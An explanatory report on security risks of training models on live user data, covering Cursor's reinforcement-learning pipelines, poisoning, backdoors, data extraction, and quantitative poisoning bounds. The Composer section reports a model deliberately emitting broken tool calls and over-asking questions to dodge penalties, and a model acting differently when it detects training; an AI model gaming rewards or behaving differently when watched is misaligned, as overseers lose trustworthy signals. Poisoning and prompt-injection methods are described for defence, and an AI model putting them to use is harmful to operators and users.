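# Training on Live User Data: Poisoning, Data Extraction and the Controls Against Them

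## How deployed models learn from the people who use them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data. In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains a model once, releases it and leaves the weights alone. Many operators instead record what users type, click, rate and correct, and put some of those records back into training, so users' behaviour partly determines how the next version differs from the current one. Spam filters, fraud detectors and coding assistants can all learn this way. This complicates security because users write some of the training data, and the operator rarely knows who all of them are.

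In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, defines continual learning as any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. Its example is an operator adding one data point to a k-nearest-neighbour model that is already running. Such a model stores labelled examples and classifies a new item by finding the k examples most similar to it and returning the label most of them have. Adding a point therefore changes the model's behaviour without a training job. With k = 1, the new point immediately decides the answer for every input closer to it than to any other stored example. With k = 3, when it is among the three nearest points, its label is returned if at least one of the other two shares it.

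The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a 2024 revision of the same guidance, keeps the definition but drops the example. Neither edition specifically covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, because developers build such systems differently. This is a gap for anyone securing a live-learning product, since the coding models used as the main example below learn through reinforcement learning.

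### The training cycle

Data follows the same loop in every product. The operator serves a checkpoint, one saved version of the model, to users. Software in the product records the input, the model's output and what the user did next. Another program turns these records into training examples, using people's decisions about what the behaviour means, such as that pressing a key counts as approval or an annoyed reply counts as a complaint. A rating, click, edit, report or follow-up message that becomes a label or a reward is called a feedback signal. Filters remove records that the operator does not want, such as duplicates or spam, and training adjusts the model on the rest. The operator then tests the new checkpoint and, if the results are good enough, releases it, and recording starts again. The flow of data from the live system into the next update is called the training stream.

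Unlike in one-off training, a released model that learns from its users helps produce its own future training data, since users can only accept, reject or rate what it shows them. If an update makes the model stop offering some kind of answer, users can no longer provide feedback on that kind of answer.

### Ways of learning from use

Systems differ in how soon a record affects the model and whether anyone can inspect the record first. At one extreme, an online learning algorithm updates the model after every example. This lets the system adapt immediately, but bad records take effect just as quickly, and there is no natural point to test the updated model before the next user interacts with it.

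In periodic retraining, a provider collects records for a day, a week or several months, then trains the model on the whole batch. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), most providers of large language models, the text-predicting models behind chatbots, were releasing a new model only every few months in September 2025, after training on fixed datasets or paying people to label data. A longer interval leaves the model more out of date but gives the provider more time for checks.

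Models can be trained on ratings, in which users mark an answer as good or bad or pick the better of two. Developers often use these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. They then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rating on one conversation can therefore influence answers to very different questions.

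Reinforcement learning from use replaces explicit ratings with a reward, a number that the operator's software calculates from what happens after the model acts. Training then makes high-reward actions more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model, Tab, this way. Tab suggested edits as programmers typed and handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor recorded which suggestions they accepted.

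Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Showing it therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

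The update itself follows a standard formula, the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the situation (in Tab's case, the state of the user's code), a for the model's action, π for the probability of that action in that situation, and R for the reward. Each recorded action changes the weights in proportion to its reward. A positive reward makes the model more likely to repeat the action, and a negative reward makes it less likely. A reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, which later caused trouble for Cursor.

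Some products learn from users by storing text instead of updating the model's weights. Cursor's Bugbot, an agent that reviews proposed code changes, has done this since April 2026. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it draws on downvotes of its comments, developers' replies to them, and human reviewers' remarks about problems it missed. Bugbot uses this feedback to write candidate rules, which it tests on incoming changes. If a candidate gathers enough support, Bugbot adds it to the instructions for future reviews, and it can disable an active rule that keeps drawing negative reactions. By the time of the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had turned the feature on, and it had produced more than 44,000 rules.

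*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a related design that goes further by turning every review comment a developer accepts into a lasting rule in a version-controlled instruction file. Both designs count as continual learning under the NCSC's definition, and a single comment may be enough to change how the second one behaves. However, an administrator can read a stored rule, see which change introduced it, and delete it, none of which is possible when the learned behavior is spread across millions of weights.

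### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's larger model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how the company extended the Tab method to Composer. SpaceX has since acquired the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and the product took the name Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The details below describe the system as it was in March, and it may have changed since.

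Each cycle began on the user's machine, where Cursor's editor turned the programmer's actions into signals. Back-end systems collected billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint and converted them into rewards, which Cursor used to update all of the model's weights. The company then ran automated tests on the updated checkpoint, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks, to check that nothing had become significantly worse. If the results were good, Cursor released the checkpoint. Each cycle took about five hours, so users could encounter several new versions of the model in one day. Jackson and colleagues describe no screening for hostile accounts or manipulated feedback, although Cursor may well have had some.

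The evidence that this improved the product comes from Cursor itself. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes, the company measured these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change reported by Cursor |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the error margins or the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the gains are. The measures of improvement are also of the same general kind as the feedback that supplied the rewards. Still, the results make it plausible that live feedback carries usable information, and they explain why a company would want it.

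Cursor also wanted to train on live user data because simulation has limits. Developers usually train coding agents in artificial environments that imitate a programmer's computer. These environments can copy the computer quite well, but users are much harder to simulate because they give vague instructions, change course and get irritated, and a model that simulates them introduces errors of its own. Federico Cassano of Cursor said, in a conversation published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that Cursor's model could sometimes detect whether it was running in a fake environment, and that it behaved differently in training than in production.

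Policy gradient training also gives developers a reason to release checkpoints quickly. The formula averages over actions taken by the model being trained, so data collected before an update describes a slightly different model. The only way to get matching data, called on-policy data, is to put the new checkpoint in front of users. For Tab, Cursor had cut the time needed to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step to between one and a half and two hours. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that even on-policy data is noisy and only large batches show progress, and that stale data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

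Operators outside coding keep training their models because inputs change over time, and a model trained on last year's inputs makes more mistakes on this year's. The NCSC lists keeping up with these changes as an advantage of continual learning, and adds that a model that keeps changing is harder for an attacker to study.

Live data has not replaced simulation, however. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, also draws on its users. It traces everything in its training run to its production environment or to feedback from real users, though that is a looser connection than updating a model's weights every five hours.

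### When the reward teaches the wrong thing

Composer twice learned something from its training stream that nobody at Cursor wanted it to learn. Composer issues tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Some of these calls were malformed, and at first Cursor discarded those examples from training. In reinforcement learning, discarding an example amounts to giving it a reward of zero, even though it looks like ordinary data cleaning.

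Suppose, for illustration, that a successful task earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A broken tool call does better, earning 0 because it removes the example from training. With each update, training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely but didn't penalize broken calls, so the share of broken calls grew. Composer learned to emit them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

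The second, subtler failure came from the part of Composer's reward that depended on its edits. Composer was not penalised for code it had not written, so when an edit looked risky, it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never penalised it for asking too many questions. Left unchecked, the shift towards questions would have sharply reduced the rate of edits. Staff noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

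Tab's reward used the same zero deliberately, to teach the model when not to make a suggestion, whereas in Composer it was accidental. It arose there once from a rule about which records to discard and once from an oversight about what to count.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such failures, because real users have work to do and will not put up with a model that cheats, whereas in a simulation cheating only raises the score. They add that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. In both of these cases it did not, and in the second somebody discovered this only by watching the edit rate. Neither case involved an attacker. Cursor's users were behaving normally, and a small error in how the company collected or scored their data was enough to teach the model the wrong behaviour. An attacker could exploit the same training process by deliberately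 producing misleading records.

### Attacks on what a model learns and on what it retains

Poisoning means supplying training data to change the model's later behaviour. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer, or may want the system to refuse, block or fail on legitimate use, which is called an availability attack. The NCSC cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a system harmed by learning from unmonitored conversations. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker has chosen. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code except in files that mention a certain project name, so tests that never include the name would not detect the problem.

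Other attacks, known as extraction, recover training data, or facts about it, from the system that learned from it. For instance, a user might get a chatbot to reproduce a phone number that somebody else once typed in. Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Many models are measurably more confident about examples they trained on, so an attacker can compare the model's confidence on different records. Learning that a record was included can itself do harm. If a dataset was drawn from one clinic's patients, for example, membership reveals that a person was a patient there. Terms vary between sources, and the NCSC uses "model extraction" for copying the model itself and "data extraction" for the attacks described here.

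An attacker who poisons a training stream works through the product, where he can use an ordinary account to supply both the input and the judgement on the output. If the operator releases a checkpoint every few hours, he may be able to see the same day whether the attack worked and adjust it. By contrast, an attacker who plants text on a public web page has to hope that a crawler collects it, that it survives filtering, and that a training run months later uses it.

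In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a running model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The NCSC groups this with evasion attacks, which feed a finished model an input designed to make it fail. No training takes place, so the weights do not change and the effect normally ends with the session. The effect can last longer if the agent saves the injected text as a memory or a rule, or if the operator logs the conversation and trains on it. In either case the attack has become poisoning, because the injected text is now data that changes later behaviour.

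## Mapping who can write to the training data and who can read it

To secure a training stream, an operator first needs to know every point where outsiders can put data in or get data out. Some of these points are easy to miss because no permission system lists them. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, gives the example of an image-sharing site with a button for reporting violent pictures. Users have no permission to change the site's moderation model, but if the site trains the model on their reports, they can change it indirectly by reporting harmless pictures as violent.

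### What to record about an entry point

For each entry point, the map should record who can write to it and what it takes to get an account. The NCSC tells operators to ask whether their data comes from trusted users or whether anyone can supply it. On a company's internal tool, an outsider would have to steal an employee's login. On a free public service, an outsider needs only an email address and can have many of them. *Security and Privacy* points out that software deals with accounts rather than people, so a thousand accounts may belong to a thousand customers or to one person. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's defences against abuse, describes busy black markets in accounts and IP addresses. It names limits on each account's activity as a major cause of these markets, since the limits give attackers a reason to buy more accounts.

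The map should also record what each writer controls. A training example usually has an input, an answer, and a label rating the answer. Someone who can only rate answers is limited to what the model produces, while someone who can edit an answer writes the text that the next model will imitate. Attackers can also combine limited kinds of access. On the image-sharing site, an attacker who wants someone else's picture removed cannot edit it, but he can upload several similar pictures from one account, report them as violent from another, and hope that the next model labels the target picture violent too.

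The map should also show when the data takes effect and whether anything multiplies it before training. Text that a model retrieves from a database can change an answer immediately and then affect the weights at the next update. Copying, reweighting and sharing with other systems can make one record count many times. The NCSC notes that learning on a user's own device, by contrast, changes only one copy of the model, though some designs send these updates to a central version.

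### A support assistant retrained every week

An imaginary online retailer has a support assistant that answers questions about orders, refunds and repairs. Every week the retailer trains it on 200,000 rated conversations from 50,000 customer accounts. An account is free and requires a working email address. The assistant can look up orders and product pages, and human agents take over when it fails.

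| Entry point | Who can write, and the cost | What the writer controls | When it takes effect | What can multiply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any customer; a free account | The input and, by steering the assistant, part of the answer | Next weekly update | Paraphrases that the retailer generates from well-rated conversations |
| Ratings | Any customer; a free account | The label | Next weekly update | Extra weight on the rarer kind of rating |
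| Implicit signals, such as reopening a ticket | Any customer; a free account | The label, through the retailer's rule for interpreting behaviour | Next weekly update | High volume, since nearly every conversation produces some |
| Abuse reports | Any customer; a free account | The label | At once if a report hides an answer, then at the next update | Extra weight on rare reports |
| Tool outputs, such as product reviews and order notes | Customers and sellers; the price of an order or a seller's account | Part of the input | At once in the conversation, then at the next update | Every conversation that retrieves the same text |
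| Device telemetry, such as app version and time | Anyone able to imitate the app's requests; mostly skill | Metadata attached to the example | Next weekly update | Sampling rules that favour certain devices or times |
| Upstream databases, such as suppliers' product data | Suppliers and whoever can submit data to them; varies | The input, or the label if the feed includes one | At the next import, then at the next update | Every company that uses the same database |
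| Human agents and labellers | Staff and contractors; a job or a stolen login | The answer or the label | Next weekly update | Extra weight on examples from trusted people |

Telemetry belongs in the table because training programs may use it to sort and filter records. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) warn that attackers may be able to tamper with metadata and can easily control network lag, which matters if the model depends on when data arrives. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on computer systems, notes in *Data* that an attacker can also poison a private dataset by altering the labels that a hired labelling service produces.

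The retailer's average account supplies four conversations a week. To reach a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker has to supply 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations, which takes 500 accounts at the average pace. But unless the retailer caps what each account can contribute, the attacker can exceed that pace. If he scripts 100 short conversations a day from each account, each one supplies 700 a week and he needs only three accounts. The retailer therefore needs to know how much its busiest accounts contribute, as well as how many accounts it has.

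An attacker who wrote a small share of the training data overall can also have written a large share of the data on one subject. Suppose that 1,000 of the week's conversations are about repairing one model of washing machine, and that the attacker wrote 500 of them. The attacker has supplied 0.25% of the training data but half of the data on those repairs.

Ordinary data preparation can increase the attacker's share further. Suppose that 190,000 of the ratings are positive and 10,000 are negative, and that the retailer includes each negative example 19 times so that both kinds have equal weight in training. If the attacker's 2,000 conversations all have negative ratings, they become 38,000 of 380,000 examples, and his poisoning rate rises from 1% to 10%. Bursztein warns operators against this kind of overweighting when users report a classifier's mistakes.

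### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Attackers have used several of these channels against real products, although the public evidence about the results is thin.

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to talk like a young American. Within hours it began parroting users, and it eventually generated racially and politically charged remarks of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. A spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, then apologised and wrote that a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

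Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, and it is unclear how much Tay learned from the attack. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that some of the offensive tweets came from people asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which involves no learning. Other offensive replies were Tay's own, and could have come from updated weights, stored messages or just the current conversation. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website promised that it got smarter the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be "more personalized". That could mean anything from remembering one user's name to retraining the whole model.

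MITRE, like the NCSC, nevertheless classes the case as poisoning, according to the copy of its record in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*. Hostile users got a public chatbot to produce abuse within a day of its release, but the case doesn't show how many messages it takes to change a model's weights.

Gmail's spam filter provides clearer evidence that attackers target feedback signals. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the classifier's learned boundary between good and bad mail. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. A spammer who also controls some receiving accounts supplies both the input, by writing the email, and the label, by reporting it. Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or whether any of the attempts made the filter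 worse.

He also describes attackers using feedback against other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Such ratings can do harm even if no model is trained on them, but if an operator does train on them, they can also affect later decisions. Attackers sometimes give innocent people's content fake approval, either to cover their tracks or to get those people punished. An investigator therefore cannot assume that the person who benefits from suspicious feedback is the one who supplied it.

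VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for many antivirus products to examine, and security companies use the uploads as data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers discovered that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants would not run, but several vendors still began to classify them as that ransomware family, according to the last step of the record, which PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* reproduces.

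The uploads affected several companies at once through one upstream database. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown. The misclassified files were the uploads themselves, which is much less harmful than an antivirus product blocking other people's software. In 2015, an antivirus company alleged an attack of that more harmful kind. According to *Security and Privacy*, it accused a competitor of uploading harmless files to a web portal as viruses, which led to false alarms for users.

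### The program that collects the data

An attacker may also bypass the product and attack the collector, the program that copies records from the live service into training storage. The retailer's collector needs credentials for both the conversation database and the training storage, so it connects two environments that the retailer might otherwise keep apart. An intruder who reaches it from the training side can use its credentials to read customers' conversations. An intruder who reaches it from the live side can write training examples directly, without opening an account or staying within any limit on ratings. Intruders already inside a network may look for this kind of connection. MITRE describes them moving through the network towards training pipelines, model registries and experiment trackers.

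The map should therefore list the collector's own permissions, including which tables it can read, whether it can write to the live database, and who can change its code. McGraw and colleagues suggest asking who has access to stored data and why. The operator should also map the path a finished checkpoint takes back to the live service, because anyone who can replace the file on the way can change the assistant without touching its training data.

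### What people can read back

The same retailer has at least five exits:

| Exit | Who can read it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Any customer | Text that the model memorised from other customers' conversations |
| Scores, such as the model's confidence | Engineers, and customers if the interface returns them | Evidence that a particular record was in the training data |
| Successive checkpoints | Any customer who asks the same questions every week | What changed after a particular week's data |
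| Stored logs | Staff with access, or an intruder | Whole conversations, including passwords that customers pasted in |
| Human review | Employees and contractors | The conversations that the retailer sends them to check or label |

Poisoners can also use the outputs and scores to check whether an attack worked. Bursztein advises operators to reveal as little as possible to people probing a system and to delay any feedback they do give. The NCSC recommends giving each class of user a different level of detail. A customer may need only the answer, while an engineer investigating an error needs confidence values to several decimal places. The NCSC adds that showing results on a dashboard while restricting access by programs can make an attacker's task much harder. The attacker can then no longer easily automate thousands of queries.

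Logs are harder to restrict because the operator needs them for security as well as training. MITRE recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs to help staff detect attacks, but it also lists the data people generate by using a model as something attackers collect. An attacker who copies the logs gets the conversations without having to extract them from the model.

### How threat catalogues describe the problem

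An operator can check the finished map against published catalogues of attacks, but these divide the problem differently. In a 2020 analysis for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, McGraw and colleagues treat attacks on live learning as a separate category, "online system manipulation", and list it third among their top ten risks. In this attack, somebody feeds inputs to a system that is still learning and slowly retrains it to do the wrong thing. McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider where the data comes from, which algorithm learns from it, and how the system operates.

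Their summary mentions only system input, which leaves out an attacker who just submits ratings. In a separate entry on data poisoning, they advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. The retailer can estimate this fraction from its account counts. The institute (BIML) has since adapted its analysis to large language models and identified 81 risks.

The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One of those capabilities is control over labels, so the scheme can separate a customer who only rates answers from one who writes the whole example. But the division between training and deployment is hard to apply to live learning, because the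 same support conversation belongs to both.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* lists questions for reviewers, including how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data and whether it trains on user input. The second question can reveal that a training stream exists, but a "yes" doesn't distinguish a customer who clicks a thumbs-up from an agent who rewrites an answer, even though the agent has far more control over what the model learns.

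MITRE has made its description of poisoning more relevant to live learning. An older version, *Poison Training Data*, refers only to changes in data or labels, while the July 2026 wording adds the manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes". The newer entry still describes only two routes, gaining access to a training pipeline and compromising the supply chain, and a customer with a free account needs neither to poison the data. MITRE covers account creation in a separate entry, so a reader has to combine the two to recognise the attack on Gmail.

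ATLAS also grades the evidence for each attack, which can help an operator decide what to deal with first. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that an attack has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades training data poisoning as "Realized", along with the general entry for extracting private information through a model's query interface. Within that entry, it grades copying the model as "Realized", which may explain the general grade, but membership inference and the reconstruction of training data as only "Feasible". An operator who looked only at the general entry could therefore overestimate the evidence that attackers have extracted training data in practice.

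## Calculating how far injected data can move a model, and how training can cap it

Once an operator has estimated what share of the training stream an attacker can supply, the next step is to work out what that share can do to the model. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, but the calculation for a very simple learner takes only a few lines and shows which features of a training process help the attacker.

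### A detector that follows its data

The simple learner here is an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs. It treats each input as a point and keeps a running centre, the average of the points it has learned from. If a new point lies within a distance r of the centre, the detector accepts it as normal and uses it to update the centre. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and does not learn from the point. The attacker wants the detector to accept an input it would currently flag, so he adds data to drag the centre towards that input. He cannot alter anyone else's data.

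The attacker's best choice is always a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of his target, because the detector would reject a point farther out and a nearer one would move the centre less. We first assume that he is the only one sending data.

If the detector averages its whole history and starts from n points, the first attack point moves the centre by r/(n+1), the next by r/(n+2), and so on. After i attack points the total shift D, measured in multiples of r, is

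D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, a shift of 3r takes about 19,085 points.

Many live systems instead use a fixed step to keep up with change. With a step of 0.001, the new centre is c + 0.001(x − c), where c is the old centre and x is the new point. Each attack point then moves the centre by 0.001r, and 3,000 of them move it by 3r.

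| Shift the attacker wants | Points needed if the detector averages all history | Points needed with a fixed step of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 19,085 | 3,000 |

The columns differ because the fixed-step rule gives older data less weight than new data. Under both rules, the centre reaches 3r when the original 1,000 honest points carry about 5% of the weight in the average. A detector that averages all history weights every point equally, so the attacker has to outnumber the honest points by 19 to one. With a fixed step, each update multiplies the weight of all older data by 0.999, so 3,000 updates reduce the honest points' share to about 5%.

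These results agree with the published analyses. Nelson and Joseph (2006), in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model*, found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the shift if the detector keeps all past data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived the logarithmic bound above and showed that with a fixed window of n points the shift is i/n. In their simulations, the shift still grew linearly when the detector discarded the stored point most similar to the new one, even though this rule preserves variety, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions.

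Keeping all history is a poor defence. It protects mainly against large shifts, as the first row of the table shows, and many attacks need only a small one. It also defeats the purpose of learning from live data because, as Kloft and Laskov point out, a detector that never discards old data gradually loses its ability to follow legitimate changes.

Updating in batches helps more against large shifts. If the detector judges a whole week's data against last week's centre, every accepted point lies within r of that centre, so one update always moves it by less than r. For the detector that averages all history and starts from 1,000 points, an attacker needs at least 255,000 points to shift the centre by 3r in four updates, but only about 34,400 to do it in ten. Less frequent updates therefore force an attacker who wants a fast shift to inject far more data, but they also leave the model more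 outdated.

### What honest data does to the attack

In a live system other people keep sending data too. Suppose that the attacker supplies a fraction p of the stream and that all honest points sit at the true centre. Each honest point pulls the detector back by 0.001 times its current shift, c. The average change per update is therefore

0.001 × [pr − (1 − p)c]

which falls to zero when c = pr/(1 − p). At a 5% share the shift settles at about 0.05r, at 10% it settles at 0.11r, and at 20% it settles at 0.25r. An attacker who stays at the same share cannot get past this ceiling by continuing for longer.

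The detector's memory affects only how quickly it reaches the ceiling. With p = 10%, the fixed-step detector reaches nine tenths of the ceiling after about 2,560 points from all sources, while the detector that averages its whole history needs about 11,900.

At p = 50% the ceiling equals r, and at higher values of p the bound fails. Once the centre has moved more than r from the honest points, the detector rejects them as anomalies, so they no longer pull it back. Only the attacker's points then affect the centre, so the attacker can move it any distance.

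Kloft and Laskov derive the same ceiling, but they assume that the detector always accepts honest points. Real honest points are spread out, so the detector starts to lose some of them long before its centre has moved by r, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. To deal with this, they add a safety rule. If the share of honest inputs that the detector flags rises above a limit α, the operator restores a safe state and temporarily turns learning off. The average shift then stays below

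[p + α(1 − p)] / [(1 − p)(1 − α)]

times r. With p = 10% and α = 0.5%, this gives 0.117r, only slightly above the 0.111r of the simpler formula. The rule depends on a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding incoming data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to make one. The detector then learns a day late.

By the same formula, an attacker who needs a shift of D radii must supply at least D/(1 + D) of the data. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had already proved a limit of the same form for classifiers in general. If a learner must keep its error rate below ε, the attacker's share of the training data must generally be less than ε/(1 + ε).

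### A test on real web traffic

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter, peer-reviewed version of the work, tests the ceiling using requests to a research institute's web server. The data consisted of 2,950 normal requests and 69 attacks from 20 classes, generated with the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. The formula predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the class. For one attack on Microsoft's web server software, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the simulated poisoning failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%.

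The prediction is very close, but the percentages apply only to this detector and these attacks. All 20 classes lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so a small shift was enough for the detector to accept them.

Kloft and Laskov suggest that needing this much traffic could be a major obstacle on busy sites, but that depends on how easily an attacker can generate it. If the online retailer doesn't cap conversations per account and each account sends 700 scripted conversations a week, an attacker needs only 43 free accounts to supply 15% of the weekly data.

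### Raising the dose slowly

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning of a more complicated detector that watches traffic across a whole network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much variation falls outside them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send irregular junk traffic, known as chaff, along it. This makes traffic on the route more variable, so at the next retraining PCA captures that variation as normal and the detector misses the later flood.

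The researchers simulated this with data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main nodes and 144 possible flows between them. Each week of data contained 2,016 measurements, one every five minutes. In early tests, the detector missed 4% of floods when it had trained on clean data. The attacker could see how busy his own entry link was and added more chaff at busier times. When the chaff raised traffic on the affected links by 4% on average, the share of missed floods doubled. When it raised traffic by 10%, the detector missed 24% of floods.

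The attacker can also spread the poisoning over many weeks, a method called "Boiling Frog". Each week he sends slightly more chaff, and each retraining makes the current amount look normal to the detector, so the next increase stands out less. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates substantially increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. At 15% growth the amount of chaff doubles in five weeks, and at 1% it takes about 70. An operator who compares each week's data only with the previous week's will see very little change, so he also needs to compare it with data from before the attack could have begun.

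Antidote, the group's defence, replaces PCA with a variant that is less sensitive to extreme points, and it sets the alarm threshold differently. On clean data it performed about as well as the original. Under 10% chaff the original became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while Antidote was only slightly affected. Not every defence preserves performance this well. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, which estimates how many poisoned points an attacker needs against three other kinds of detector, also tests a defence that looks for the drift that poisoning causes. It could detect attacks, but it degraded performance.

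### Attackers who plan ahead

An attacker can also choose when to send data to a live learner. With a fixed step size of 0.001, 1,000 honest points reduce the effect of one earlier attack point to 37% of its original size. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on a particular day would therefore send most of the poison shortly before it.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) treats this kind of planning as an optimisation problem, and distinguishes an attacker who cares only about the final model from one who wants the model to perform badly throughout the stream. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers an attacker with less information, who must alter each example as it arrives without knowing what comes next. It treats the model as a machine that the attacker steers, and uses methods from control engineering to choose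 each alteration. The attacks were nearly optimal in experiments, so hiding future data from an attacker may not offer much protection.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) describes a two-phase attack. The attacker first feeds the model poisoned batches that leave its accuracy intact but make it unusually sensitive to a later batch. In image-recognition experiments, a single update on that later batch then caused a large drop in accuracy. If the operator removes only the last batch, the model remains sensitive and the attacker can try again.

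These attackers all have considerable power over the data, but more limited ones can also do harm. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, consider an attacker who can replace each training example with probability p, but only with correctly labelled examples. Such an attacker can still increase the model's error on an example of their choice. Checking labels is therefore not enough, because the choice of correctly labelled examples also affects what the model learns.

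In reinforcement learning, the attacker may be able to alter the reward. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study when an attacker can make a learner adopt a chosen behaviour while keeping the total change to the reward negligible relative to the length of training. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner behaves as intended and changes it otherwise. If this works, the learner soon deviates rarely, so the attacker needs to make few further changes.

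Altering rewards does not always let an attacker steer a learner, because the learner generalises from one action to another. Suppose that a learner chooses between discounts of 0%, 10% and 20%, and assumes that the reward changes in a straight line with the size of the discount. It then always expects the reward for 10% to be the average of the other two. An attacker can make 0% or 20% look best, but cannot make 10% look better than both. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that separates the two cases, for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in some known features. If the attacker can make his chosen behaviour look strictly better than the alternatives, the amount of tampering he needs grows more slowly than the length of training. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard algorithm with no defences. The proof covers only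 linear problems, and assumes an attacker who sees everything and can alter any reward. An attacker who poisons a model through ratings normally sees and controls much less.

### Poisoning more than one stage

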